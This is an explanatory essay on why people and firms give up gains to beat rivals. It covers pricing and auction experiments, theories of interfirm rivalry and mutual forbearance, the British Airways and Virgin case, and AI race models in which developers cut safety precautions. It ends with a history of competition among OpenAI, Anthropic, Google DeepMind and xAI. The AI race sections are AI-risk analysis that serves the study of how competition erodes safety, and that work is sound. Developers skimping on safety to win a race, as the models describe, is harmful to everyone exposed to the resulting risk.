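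The weight *w* can't explain the difference between the two versions. In both, the low price costs Big Guys $40 million and Other Guys $140 million, so anyone with a weight above about 0.29 should choose it in both. A plausible explanation is that people care specifically about finishing ahead. Big Guys finishes ahead whatever price it chooses in the harm version, but only with the low price in the beat version. However, the difference was not consistent when Armstrong and Collopy changed the question.

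| Question | Own profits only | Harm | Beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which price for the next 5 years? | 14% | 34% | 60% |
| Which price for the next 20 years? | 12% | 45% | 30% |
| Which manager to promote, after 5 years? | – | 40% | 51% |
| Which manager to promote, after 20 years? | – | 25% | 30% |
| Which manager to keep, if their divisions are worth the same? | – | 52% | 34% |

The percentages are the shares of people who made the less profitable choice. The later questions were meant to rule out the most obvious objection, that a low price might drive the competitor out of business and so raise later profits. In the promotion questions, the profits were already in the past and all the competitors had survived, yet many people still favoured the manager who had earned less. They may have reasoned that a manager who out-earned his competitor must be good at the job, which would be a sensible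 use of relative results rather than a wish to beat anyone.

People's explanations suggest that many did want to win. Of the 107 who mentioned competitors when asked for their reasons, 83% had made the less profitable choice. One wrote, "I would definitely pay to harm my competitors." No real money was at stake, so this was easy for him to say. The instructions may also have suggested that the competitor's profits mattered, since there was no other obvious reason to list them.

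Armstrong and Green (2006) review later evidence in *Competitor-oriented Objectives*. In a 2002 experiment by Arnett and Hunt, 365 MBA students with at least three years' business experience imagined owning the company and chose among four prices. Of these students, 56% gave up profits to harm the competitor. In a 1997 pricing game by Griffith and Rust, MBA students' pay partly depended on their profits. They could have made $20 by all charging $1.50, but they made $7.19 on average when playing one another. Most charged close to $1.36, the price that maximized the gap between a player's profit and the others'. However, we would also expect players to undercut one another in ordinary price competition.

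Armstrong and Collopy also looked at 20 large American companies whose pricing goals an economist had studied in the 1940s and 1950s. Companies that aimed for market share earned lower returns on investment between 1947 and 1955 than those that aimed for profit (a correlation of −.43), and the pattern continued until 1982. All four companies that aimed only for profit survived, while four of the six that aimed only for market share failed. But the companies came from different industries, with DuPont and General Electric at the profit end of the scale and a grocery chain and a steelmaker at the other. The correlation was strongest (−.54) for 1938–46, before the economist's interviews. Armstrong and Collopy take this as evidence that poor results in the 1950s had not led companies to adopt market-share goals, but lasting differences between industries would explain it just as well.

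Better evidence that managers care about rank comes from real jobs. Doukas, Raymond and Shvets (2024) studied managers in a large firm that awarded bonuses through a tournament. In *Rank vs Money*, they estimate that moving from the bottom to the top of the ranking was worth up to $4,500 a year to the average manager, or 48% of the average annual performance bonus, apart from the money that came with it. But the managers were competing with colleagues, and the estimate doesn't show whether they cared more about beating some than others.

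### Competition near the top

The choice between $500 each and $600 against $800 comes from a series of studies on rank, eight of which Garcia, Tor and Gonzalez report in *Ranks and rivals* (2006). In the first three, people were less willing to maximize joint gains when they and a competitor ranked second and third than when they ranked 202nd and 203rd. The next three showed a similar effect near the bottom of a ranking and near an important threshold in the middle. The last two suggested that the effect did not depend entirely on how similar the competitors were or how much the activity mattered to them.

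*Preferences for rank in competition* notes that the profits and grades in these choices were hypothetical. Garcia and colleagues also cite an analysis of real trades in Major League Baseball, in which highly ranked teams were less willing than middle-ranked ones to trade outstanding players with each other. But highly ranked teams have a practical reason to avoid such trades, since a star who joins another contender could help it beat his old team to the championship.

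If these findings apply to companies, the two leaders in a market may give up more to beat each other than they would if both ranked in the middle. This could happen even if they had only just started competing, so an analyst might mistake it for rivalry built up over past contests.

### Auctions

Auctions make it easy to spend money on beating someone. Economists and psychologists use the term "auction fever" for bidding past one's own limit in the excitement of the contest. According to the 2013 review by Garcia and colleagues, a 2005 study by Gillian Ku, Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan found that people were more likely to exceed their limits when they faced a few other bidders than when they faced many. With few opponents, a bidder can pay attention to each one. But he also has a better chance of winning, as the review notes, so he may have practical reasons to keep bidding.

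In a dollar auction, the two highest bidders both pay but only the highest gets the dollar. Final bids are usually well over a dollar. Armstrong and Collopy attribute this mainly to a wish to stop the other person from winning. But people who care only about money can also end up bidding too much. Someone who has bid 95 cents and sees a bid of $1 will lose 95 cents by stopping, but only 5 cents if a bid of $1.05 wins. The other bidder can then make the same calculation, so the bids can keep rising.

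A company bidding against a competitor has another reason to pay more than the asset is worth by itself. Suppose a target would add $20 billion to the buyer's value, and the buyer would lose $3 billion of its existing business if a competitor bought the target instead. These figures are invented. A buyer who cares only about money should be willing to bid up to $23 billion. If the competitor would gain $4 billion by winning and the buyer puts a weight of 0.5 on that gain, the limit rises to $25 billion:

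*highest worthwhile bid = value of the target + loss if the competitor wins + w × competitor's gain*

An outsider usually sees only the winning bid, and so can't tell how much each part contributed to the price. Boston Scientific, for example, bought Guidant after bidding against Johnson & Johnson. Kilduff and colleagues mention a 2006 verdict that this was "arguably the second-worst" acquisition ever, but a buyer who doesn't care about relative standing can also make a bad deal, by overestimating the damage a competitor could do with the target.

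### A model of a race to build AI

Companies in a price war lose money, but their customers pay less. If a team building a powerful AI saves time by taking fewer precautions, other people could suffer. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) analyse this problem in *Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. (Stuart Armstrong, the first author, is not the J. Scott Armstrong who ran the pricing experiments.) They assume that the first AI will be extremely powerful, so finishing first matters a great deal. The race works as follows:

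1. Each team has a capability, *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, *μ*.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is *c − s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
4. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own safe AI at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's safe AI at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind which team builds safe AI, while one with an enmity of 1 finds another team's safe AI as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out enmity above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success.

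### How safe the leader can afford to be

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The leader would like to be as safe as possible without letting the second team overtake it. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team has two options:

*stay behind: (1 − e) × s*

*overtake: s − Δ*

If the second team stays behind, the leader's AI is safe with probability *s*, and the second team values a safe AI built by the leader at 1 − *e*. To overtake, it must make up the capability gap by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ. It values its own success at 1, so overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ.

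The second team has no reason to overtake as long as *s* − Δ is no more than (1 − *e*) × *s*. Rearranging this gives *e* × *s* ≤ Δ, or *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses

*s = Δ / e, or 1 if Δ / e is greater than 1*

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, as do Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), who restate the model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. For a lead of 0.2, it gives these results:

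| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Second team's value if it stays behind | Second team's value if it overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns are equal because the leader has raised its safety as far as it can without being overtaken. With an enmity of 0.4, for example, if the leader raised its safety to 0.6, staying behind would be worth 0.36 to the second team and overtaking 0.4, so the second team would overtake.

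The model gives every team the same enmity, but with two teams only the second team's enmity affects this calculation. A leader that felt nothing toward its pursuer would still have to cut its precautions if the pursuer badly wanted to win. In college basketball, lower-ranked teams often felt strong rivalry toward leaders that did not return it. If AI teams are similar, rivalry on one side could be enough to make the race more dangerous.

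The size of the lead matters as much as enmity does. If the two teams are level (Δ = 0), the leader takes no precautions for any enmity above zero. Kilduff and colleagues expect evenly matched competitors to feel more rivalry, so small leads and high enmity may tend to occur together. The model treats them as independent, so it could underestimate how often they combine.

### More teams and more information

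Leads vary, so Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average chance of disaster over all the capabilities the teams might have. They do this for teams that know nobody's capability (including their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the following results when *μ* is 1.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
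|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The first column is the simplest to derive. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *e* × *s* to the team. But with *n* equally safe teams, the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it has made its own AI more dangerous without gaining anything. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. Two teams with an enmity of 0.5 therefore take full precautions.

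Information makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is nearly level with another knows that a small cut in safety could decide the race. At an enmity of 0.5, however, the race is safer when teams know everyone's capability than when they know only their own. A team with a large lead can then see that it doesn't need to cut safety, while a weak team that knows only its own capability will take risks in the hope that the others are weak too.

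The chance of disaster falls as *μ* rises, since skill then matters more and a team gains less from skimping on safety. If *μ* is high enough and teams know only their own capabilities, adding teams can reduce the danger, because the winner is less likely to be one of the weak teams that take risks.

### Where enmity comes from

Enmity in the model is just a number, and it could be high for several reasons. To see how it relates to caring about relative standing, suppose the losing team would still receive a share *b* of the benefit that the winner gets from a safe AI. If both teams put a weight *w* on each other's results, as in the choice between the two deals, then winning is worth 1 − *wb* and losing to a safe rival is worth *b* − *w*. Enmity is then

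*e = 1 − (b − w) / (1 − wb)*

| Loser's share of the benefit (*b*) | Weight on the rival's result (*w*) | Enmity | Leader's safety with a lead of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |

In the second row, the teams would share most of the benefit but care about beating each other. In the third, they don't care about each other's results, but the loser would miss out on half of the benefit. These two races are equally dangerous, and an outsider who saw only how much testing the teams did could not tell them apart. In the last row, enmity is as high as the model allows even though neither team has any special wish to beat the other.

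Bova and colleagues show that changing the prize can make teams behave as if they felt less enmity. They add a "windfall clause" that requires the winner to give a fixed share of its profits to good causes. Suppose the teams' enmity is 0.4 and the leader is ahead by 0.2, so the leader's safety is 0.5. If each team pledges half the prize and finds a donation only 20% as bad as a disaster, the teams behave as if their enmity were about 0.22, and the leader's safety rises to 0.9. Bova and colleagues also find that firms have the most to gain from such an agreement when the race is most dangerous. But the firms would have to trust a very powerful winner to pay, and in this version the clause takes effect only if every firm signs.

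Distrust could also raise enmity. A government might fear that another country would use a powerful AI against it, even if the AI worked as intended. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that officials would accept a double-digit risk of losing control of an AI if they thought falling behind a rival was unacceptable. This would fit the model at high enmity, but it is a prediction about how officials might reason. Worrying that another team will be careless is different, because enmity concerns how a team feels about a rival winning safely. A team with this worry might have a good reason to race even if its enmity were zero.

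The model also can't represent rivalry with one particular opponent, because each team makes only one choice and its enmity is the same toward every other team, whatever has happened between them. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that enmity could differ between teams and that the race could unfold over time, but they leave both out to keep the model simple.

### Later models and an experiment

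Some later models let the race take many rounds. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a team can follow safety procedures in each round at some cost, or ignore them and move faster. The chance of a setback grows with the share of rounds in which a team ignores them. In the main version, a setback harms only the unsafe team, whereas a disaster in the 2013 model harms everyone. A careful team can therefore win because its opponent has failed. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that others will discover a team's unsafe work and refuse to use its product, which leaves the team with nothing. Setbacks that harm only the unsafe team and the risk of discovery both give a team a selfish reason to be careful, though Bova and colleagues note that firms in models of this kind often still ignore safety unless policy gives them a reason not to.

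The 2013 finding about information may not hold when firms can adjust their speed over time. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that choose how fast to advance while facing a shared risk of disaster. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace, probably because neither will slow down for long if it can't see whether the other has done the same. Secrecy therefore seems to help in a single contest between teams that can't coordinate, but to do harm when they are trying to restrain each other. The firms in the model also race indefinitely when the risk is low but not when it is high, so greater danger can make them more careful.

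These models assume that teams calculate correctly, but real people may not. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave in a short, simplified race. Their choices depended on whether they were ahead or behind, what their opponent did, and how the first round went. This fits the 1982 finding that people who are losing care more about relative gains. But the researchers had not planned these analyses in advance, and the risk fell on the participants themselves. The experiment also varied only the size of that risk, so it can't show whether people would have been less careful against an old rival than against a stranger.

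## Whether companies can be rivals in the psychological sense

Most of the evidence on rivalry comes from people and teams who could say whom they wanted to beat. A company has no feelings, so two companies can be rivals in the psychological sense only if the people who run them or work for them feel rivalry and this feeling changes what the companies do. Kilduff (2019), in *Interfirm Relational Rivalry*, argues that some pairs of firms do develop relationships much like those between athletic teams or universities. The paper is theoretical, and it sets out propositions about how such firms compete but does not test them.

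### From people to companies

Together with points from the 2010 basketball paper, Kilduff's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The same firms meet again and again, for example in product launches and bids for customers, and build up a record of wins, losses and grievances.
2. Executives and employees remember this record.
3. A few people usually decide a firm's strategy, so their feelings about a competitor can affect what the firm does.
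4. A firm's moves against a competitor can therefore depend on the history between them as well as on current conditions.

Strategy researchers mostly assume that executives weigh the pros and cons of each decision under current market conditions. Kilduff says in NYU Stern's *“Hot Headed” Business Rivalries Impact Strategic Decision-Making* (2020), a summary of the paper, that "hot" emotional processes rooted in old rivalries also motivate them. In a simplified form, his claim about two firms, A and B, is:

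*A's moves against B = a × market overlap + b × similarity of resources + c × shared history*

If only current conditions matter, *c* should be zero, but Kilduff expects it to be positive. Suppose a software company has two competitors of the same size that sell the same products to the same customers. It has competed with one of them for 20 years, and the lead has switched between them several times. The other entered the market last year. If *c* is zero, the company should respond the same way to a price cut by either competitor. Kilduff's theory predicts a stronger response to the long-standing one.

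According to NYU Stern, he also expects that a rivalry can drive a company's decisions even after the economic competition behind it has subsided. Rivalry may also make companies more aggressive and innovative, and protect them from the complacency that often comes with age, size and success. Kilduff and colleagues had earlier suggested that a company might refuse to cooperate with a rival even when the company itself would benefit.

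Some of these predictions are better tests of the theory than others. Many companies become more innovative simply because a strong competitor is taking their customers. Without rivalry, it would be much harder to explain why a company kept spending money to hurt an old competitor that no longer threatened it.

The claim that firms meet repeatedly is the least controversial part of the argument, but it doesn't hold everywhere. Kilduff and colleagues expect rivalry to matter more in industries with a few large firms that know each other than in those with many anonymous ones. They also leave open whether rivalry differs when competition is continuous rather than split into separate matches. Companies seldom get a clear result. Two rivals can announce record sales in the same quarter, and the managers of each may believe their company won.

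### When the people who remember have left

If a company's grudge exists only in people's memories, it should fade as those people leave. Few executives run a company for 20 years, and many employees who lived through a bitter contest a decade ago will have left, some of them for the competitor.

Kilduff points to institutionalization as a key difference between rivalry among firms and among individuals. Broadly, an institutionalized rivalry has become part of an organization's customs and no longer depends on particular people. New employees might hear the old stories, see the competitor's results in every quarterly presentation and learn that their colleagues care about beating it.

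The basketball study offers some support for this. College players usually leave within four or five years, yet all-time records between two teams predicted their current rivalry better than records from the previous three seasons did, although this did not hold in the fullest analysis. Kilduff and colleagues note, however, that athletes tend to be exceptionally loyal to their organizations, which could make rivalry more common and more powerful in sport than elsewhere.

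A much longer record comes from the Palio di Siena, a horse race in which the city's districts compete using hired jockeys. Sgourev and Operti (2019), in *From Montagues to Capulets*, examined jockeys' moves between districts from 1743 to 2011, looking for moves that made economic sense but didn't happen. Jockeys tended not to move from a district to its rivals, its rivals' allies, or its allies' rivals. This tendency grew stronger over time, whereas we would expect it to fade if a developing labour market weakened old loyalties.

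Nobody alive in 2011 remembered the races of 1743, so the study is good evidence that organizations can keep a rivalry going through many generations of members. But a district of Siena is a community that many people belong to for life, and it has no shareholders. The study deals with what rivalry prevents, so it doesn't show whether rivalry would make a company attack a competitor.

Sgourev and Operti attribute the missing moves to expectations of loyalty and to group identity. A jockey might stay away from a rival district without caring whether he beats it, because he knows his usual employers would never forgive him. Similarly, a new chief executive might keep fighting an old competitor because the sales targets still refer to it, or because she thinks her staff would see a truce as weakness. History would then shape the company's moves, as Kilduff predicts, but she would feel no rivalry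 herself. An analyst who finds that history matters still has to ask whether anyone feels that beating this competitor is especially important, or whether the company is just following an old habit.

Employees who change jobs raise a different problem, because they bring their own histories with them. Grohsjean, Kober and Zucchini (2016) studied this in professional hockey, where players often face teams they used to play for. If a player tries especially hard against his old team, the feeling may come entirely from his own past, and his new team may have no particular history with that opponent. A player who took on his new team's feelings toward opponents he had never cared about would be better evidence of institutionalized rivalry. The same problem arises when people leave one AI lab to start another, since a personal quarrel can be older than the new company.

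### Loyalty and careers

Shared identity is one reason an employee might take on a rivalry that began before she arrived. According to social identity theory, which the psychologist Henri Tajfel developed in the 1970s, people adopt the identity of a group they belong to and compare that group with others. A comparison that threatens the group's identity can make them favour their own side and discriminate against the other, even if the groups are not competing for anything. Some economists have applied this idea to companies and treat identity as a substitute for pay, because an employee who identifies with her employer gains something from acting in its interest.

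In the interview with strategy+business, Kilduff suggested that members of organizations with fierce rivals may be more committed and loyal to one another. He said he was still investigating this.

There are good reasons to doubt that companies behave like the groups in most experiments. Hallila reviewed 90 articles on competition between groups, from six decades of research in psychology, economics, management and evolutionary biology. The usual finding is that competition between groups makes people cooperate more with their own group and compete harder against the other. But Hallila concludes that these findings are unlikely to carry over directly to firms. Participants in the experiments usually couldn't join the other group, whereas employees often look for jobs at competing firms. The groups also had simpler rewards and social relationships than a company does, and many of the contests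 took place only once.

Hallila's own study of the National Hockey League, covering 2014 to 2020, illustrates why careers matter. Competition among a team's own players hurt the team's results more when a contest attracted a lot of attention from other potential employers, because players then had more reason to concentrate on their individual performance. It did less harm when the contest mattered more to the players' current team.

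Contests between rivals tend to attract attention. In the basketball study, games between fiercer rivals drew larger crowds, even after adjustments for which teams were playing. A famous rivalry might therefore bring employees together, as Kilduff suggests, but it could also give them a good chance to impress their next employer. An engineer who works all weekend to release a product before a competitor does may be trying to help her company or to improve her own job prospects.

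### Who decides, and who can stop them

If a few leaders set a company's strategy, it may not matter much whether most employees share their feelings about a competitor. Organizational researchers have used psychology to explain firms' decisions since at least the 1960s. Studies have found that a firm's strategy and growth depend partly on how its performance compares with that of similar firms. Leaders' feelings about a competitor could plausibly matter too, but a firm can compare itself with similar firms without having a particular rival.

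Kilduff and colleagues expect rivalry to have less effect where government regulation, the size of the firm or a lack of resources leaves executives little freedom to act on their impulses. A board can also reject an acquisition, and a finance department can question what the company would gain from a price war.

Investors may have their own reasons to discourage fierce competition between companies. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine, a fund that owns shares in several competing airlines wants to maximize their combined value, so fierce competition between them could cost it money even if one airline gained. Such investors can put pressure on managers because the airlines rely on them for resources. An investor who owns shares in only one of the airlines would have less reason to object.

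These limits vary widely between companies. A founder who controls most of the votes doesn't have to worry that shareholders will remove him, and his employees may find it hard to tell his personal opponents from the company's. Kilduff's theory should therefore apply best to companies whose leaders have unusual power, though that power only allows a leader to act on a rivalry and isn't evidence that he feels one.

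Committees could make decisions more emotional, although they are often seen as a safeguard because several people have to agree and some may not share the leader's feelings. Kilduff and colleagues suggest that groups whose members are alike may be more likely to form rivalries and to act on them, partly because discussion can push people further in the direction they already lean. Five executives who have all lost customers to the same competitor may leave a meeting more determined to beat it than any of them was before. An executive from another industry might have asked why this competitor mattered so much.

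Rivalry can also spread between leaders and the people who work for them. Kilduff and colleagues propose that a rivalry between two influential individuals may spread to their organizations, and that a rivalry between organizations may create new ones between people in similar jobs, such as the chief financial officers of two firms. But employees who feel little attachment to their company may never adopt its rivalries, and a feud between two junior managers is likely to stay between them.

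An economic objection is that a firm that wastes money on grudges should do worse than one that doesn't, and should eventually change or fail. This is probably right about extreme cases, but the process could be slow. A company can make expensive mistakes for years if it is very profitable or its investors keep giving it money. Rivalry may also earn back some of what it costs. Kilduff and colleagues credit the rivalry between the chip makers Intel and AMD with pushing executives to innovate and look for new markets. But it is hard to know how much of this the executives would have done anyway, since each company was also a serious threat to the other's sales.

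### Mutual forbearance

Strategy research challenges Kilduff's theory more directly. In his theory, repeated contact makes firms more likely to fight, but according to the theory of mutual forbearance, contact across many markets gives them a reason not to fight.

Suppose firm A could gain $5 million by cutting its prices in one market and taking customers from firm B. If B can retaliate in only one other market, costing A $2 million, the attack is still worthwhile. If they meet in ten markets, B can retaliate in the other nine, which would cost A $18 million at the same rate. A therefore doesn't attack, and B holds back for the same reason.

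In the 1990s, Joel Baum and Helaine Korn studied how commuter airlines in California behaved when they competed in several of the same markets. Airlines that met in a few markets became more likely to enter and leave each other's markets as contact increased, but once they met in many, more contact made them less likely to do so. *Competition in a Multimarket Environment* reports similar evidence from hospitals, which were less likely to leave markets where they met many of the competitors they also faced elsewhere. The paper attributes this to weaker competition in those markets and describes the hospitals' approach as "live and let live".

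The retaliation that firms are supposed to fear also seems to be a real threat. In CEIBS's *Glue or gasoline?*, researchers report from their study of competitive wars that when firms with many markets in common go to war in one, the war is likely to spread to others.

Forbearance doesn't extend to everything firms do. *Multimarket Contact and Rivalry over Knowledge‐based Resources* found that firms with more markets in common were more likely to start patent lawsuits against each other. The paper's explanation is that contact increases the danger of imitation, and fear of retaliation isn't enough to stop firms from protecting what they know. Jin and Eapen, in *'Delayed Forbearance'*, mention earlier findings that firms hold back when making the most of existing products and markets, but not when exploring new ones.

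*Boundary conditions of the mutual forbearance hypothesis* proposes that companies show more restraint toward each other as a technology matures. It examines the idea among disk drive makers between 1991 and 1995, before the industry had settled on a dominant design. If the proposal is right, companies in a young industry may compete hard because they haven't yet learned to hold back, regardless of how they feel about each other.

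### Can both theories be right?

Kilduff and colleagues reconcile the two ideas by supposing that fear restrains what firms do in the markets they share, while the rivalry appears elsewhere. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to disprove, because an analyst could count a price war, a quiet market or a lawsuit as evidence of rivalry. To test the theory, researchers would need to say in advance where they expect the rivalry to appear.

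Patent lawsuits don't settle whether firms feel rivalry, even though firms appear less afraid of retaliation there. The explanation based on imitation also predicts more lawsuits between firms that meet in many markets, and it doesn't require anyone to feel rivalry. A sudden burst of competition after years of calm wouldn't settle the question either. Will (2011), in *A multilevel model of multimarket contact*, argues that contact across markets gradually undermines the stable conditions on which forbearance depends, so that bursts of intense competition interrupt long periods of restraint. On this view, intense competition could resume without any old resentment.

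A better test would separate past contests from present contact. Forbearance depends on how many markets two firms share today, because that determines how much each could lose, while rivalry depends on their history with each other. Firms that share many markets have usually competed for a long time, but a merger can create an exception. A firm that buys another company may suddenly share ten markets with a competitor it has hardly ever faced. Researchers could compare this pair with two old opponents that also share ten markets and are just as similar to each other.

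If only fear of retaliation matters, both pairs should behave similarly once the new competitors have had time to understand their situation. If shared history matters as well, the old opponents should attack each other more, particularly where retaliation is difficult. They might also turn down joint projects that the new pair would accept. Researchers would have to check that the old opponents weren't behaving differently just because they knew each other's weaknesses better. Still, if the old opponents behaved no differently, that would count clearly against Kilduff's theory.

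### British Airways and Virgin Atlantic

The best-known case of apparent rivalry between companies is the "dirty tricks" campaign that British Airways ran against Virgin Atlantic. Kilduff and colleagues, who rely on a 1998 book by Virgin's founder, Richard Branson, say that British Airways called Virgin's customers to tell them their flights had been cancelled. It also spread rumours about Branson's health. By one account, its chairman, Lord King, had told his chief executive to "do something about Branson". British Airways admitted to the campaign, and Virgin won a libel suit in 1993.

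If that account is accurate, the chairman saw the problem as a person as well as an airline, and other people in a large company acted on that view. This fits the idea that a rivalry between leaders can spread to their organizations. King had not founded British Airways, so the case also suggests that a leader doesn't need a founder's powers to spread a rivalry. But King may only have meant that Virgin was a commercial threat, and it competed with British Airways on profitable routes to North America. The employees who made the calls may have felt no rivalry and just done what they thought their managers wanted.

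The case also fits Kilduff's theory less well than it first appears. Virgin was much smaller than British Airways, so the two were neither similar nor evenly matched, and they had no long history together because Virgin had been flying only since 1984. In college basketball, high-status teams attracted the most rivalry, whereas Virgin was a newcomer. Virgin's provocative advertising may explain the rivalry better, because insults quickly produced a feeling of rivalry in the experiments by Yip and colleagues.

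The tactics were extreme, and they brought British Airways legal trouble and public embarrassment. Rivalry could explain them, but managers who expected nobody to find out might also have seen the campaign as a low-risk way to protect their business. It would help to know whether the airline treated other competitors the same way when they posed a similar threat on the same routes.

### Evidence about companies themselves

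Former partners are a better sign that the past matters. A CEIBS article says that alliances usually help hold firms together, but that once a competitive war breaks out, trust between partners can turn into mistrust and make the war more likely to spread. INSEAD Knowledge likewise suggests that a violation of trust, real or imagined, can trigger the most brutal kind of rivalry, and compares this to an argument between spouses. But a former partner also knows a lot about the other company's costs, plans and weaknesses, and might attack because it knows where an attack would work.

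Soltis, Sterling and colleagues (2026), in *College Football Recruiting*, studied how American college football teams compete to sign high school players. This is closer to business than a match is, because companies also compete for talented people. They defined relational rivalry by how salient a rival was to a team, how able the rival was to compete for the same players, and how similar the two were in status. Teams competed significantly more intensely when the rival was more salient, but a team may pay attention to a rival because the two keep pursuing the same players. The study also covers only sports teams, and the players they sign are worth a lot to them whoever the rival is.

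No study since 2020 appears to have asked managers throughout an industry how much rivalry they feel toward each competitor and then tracked what their companies did, though one may exist. The design could be fairly simple. Several managers at each company would rate every competitor, and researchers would isolate the relationship effect as in the basketball study. They could then test whether it predicted price cuts, product launches or lawsuits after adjusting for market overlap and similarity. Managers might be less willing than students to admit to a grudge, especially if they thought their answers could be read in court.

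Until someone does this, the case for rivalry between companies rests on two separate bodies of evidence. Organizations such as college teams and the districts of Siena can sustain a rivalry after the people who began it have gone, and individuals often treat a rival differently from other opponents. This evidence makes Kilduff's argument reasonable, but it doesn't show that *c* is above zero for companies, or how large it is. The inference from person to company is strongest when one leader makes the important decisions, has a personal history with the opponent and faces little resistance. It is much weaker for a company with a strong board and a recently hired chief executive, where the only sign of rivalry may be that the company watches its largest competitor very closely.

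## The shared histories of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI

The leaders of the four labs have more personal history with one another than most competing executives do. Sam Altman and Elon Musk founded OpenAI with several others in 2015, and wanted it to reach powerful AI before Google did. Musk left in 2018 and later started xAI. Dario Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016 and left at the end of 2020 to start Anthropic. If rivalry grows out of a shared past, it is likely among these labs.

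Nobody seems to have asked the labs' managers to rate one another as rivals, as the basketball researchers asked sportswriters to do for teams. Public records can only show whether the supposed causes of rivalry are present: similarity, repeated competition, evenness, and the emotional events that Converse and Reinhard emphasize. Comparing the six pairs of labs is useful because some pairs have much more of one cause than of another.

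### Which lab has been ahead

Epoch AI, a research organization, combines more than 50 tests of AI models into a single capability score, which is the closest thing to a record of results between the labs. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it. From then until June 2026, 17 models held the top score for a median of about seven weeks each.

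These figures make the lead look less stable than it was, because OpenAI often overtook its own models. Epoch AI's scores and release dates imply that the lead passed from one lab to another five times between September 2024 and June 2026.

| Date | Model that took the lead | Lead passed from | Lead passed to | Time until another lab led |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-mini | Anthropic | OpenAI | Six months |
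| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Two to three weeks |
| April 2025 | o3 | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Seven months |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Three weeks |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | More than six months |

Over this period, OpenAI led for all but about six weeks, and Anthropic never led after September 2024. But the margins were often tiny. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex came out on the same day in February 2026 and scored 155.6 and 155.9. In June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3, with several points of uncertainty on each. GPT-5.5 Pro is a more expensive version of GPT-5.5, which scored 158.6, lower than Fable 5.

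The labs' results look lopsided if we count how often each lab led, but close if we look at how much it led by. In the basketball study, teams felt more rivalry both when their head-to-head record was more even and when their recent games were closer, so it isn't obvious which measure is right for the labs.

The results have since become closer on both measures. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. Astra was ahead in mathematics and Fable in software engineering. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 shared the top position. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, the same as Fable 5.1. (Epoch AI re-estimates older scores from time to time, which is presumably why Fable's had risen.)

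The labs released more models in November, and there was another tie at the top of the index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, named the latest Anthropic and OpenAI models as the top two, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put both at about 174.

xAI has fallen behind. Its Grok 4 scored 147.1 in July 2025, level with the o3 model that OpenAI had released three months earlier. In April 2026, Grok 4.3 Beta scored 148.9, nine points below the leader and still below GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so nine points amounts to nearly eight months of progress.

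These scores are a rough guide to what the labs experienced. Epoch AI calculated many of them afterwards, so executives at the time may have thought a different lab was ahead. The index also measures only what models can do, not how many customers each lab has.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. On 25 May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman emailed Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". In the same email, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the researchers would earn roughly what they could at a startup.

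By November, Altman and Musk were discussing the details. In emails that OpenAI later published, Altman proposed a board of himself, Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever, with two outsiders to be added later. He and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, planned to raise $100 million. Fortune (2024) reported that Musk wanted to announce $1 billion to "avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". OpenAI says that as a nonprofit it raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

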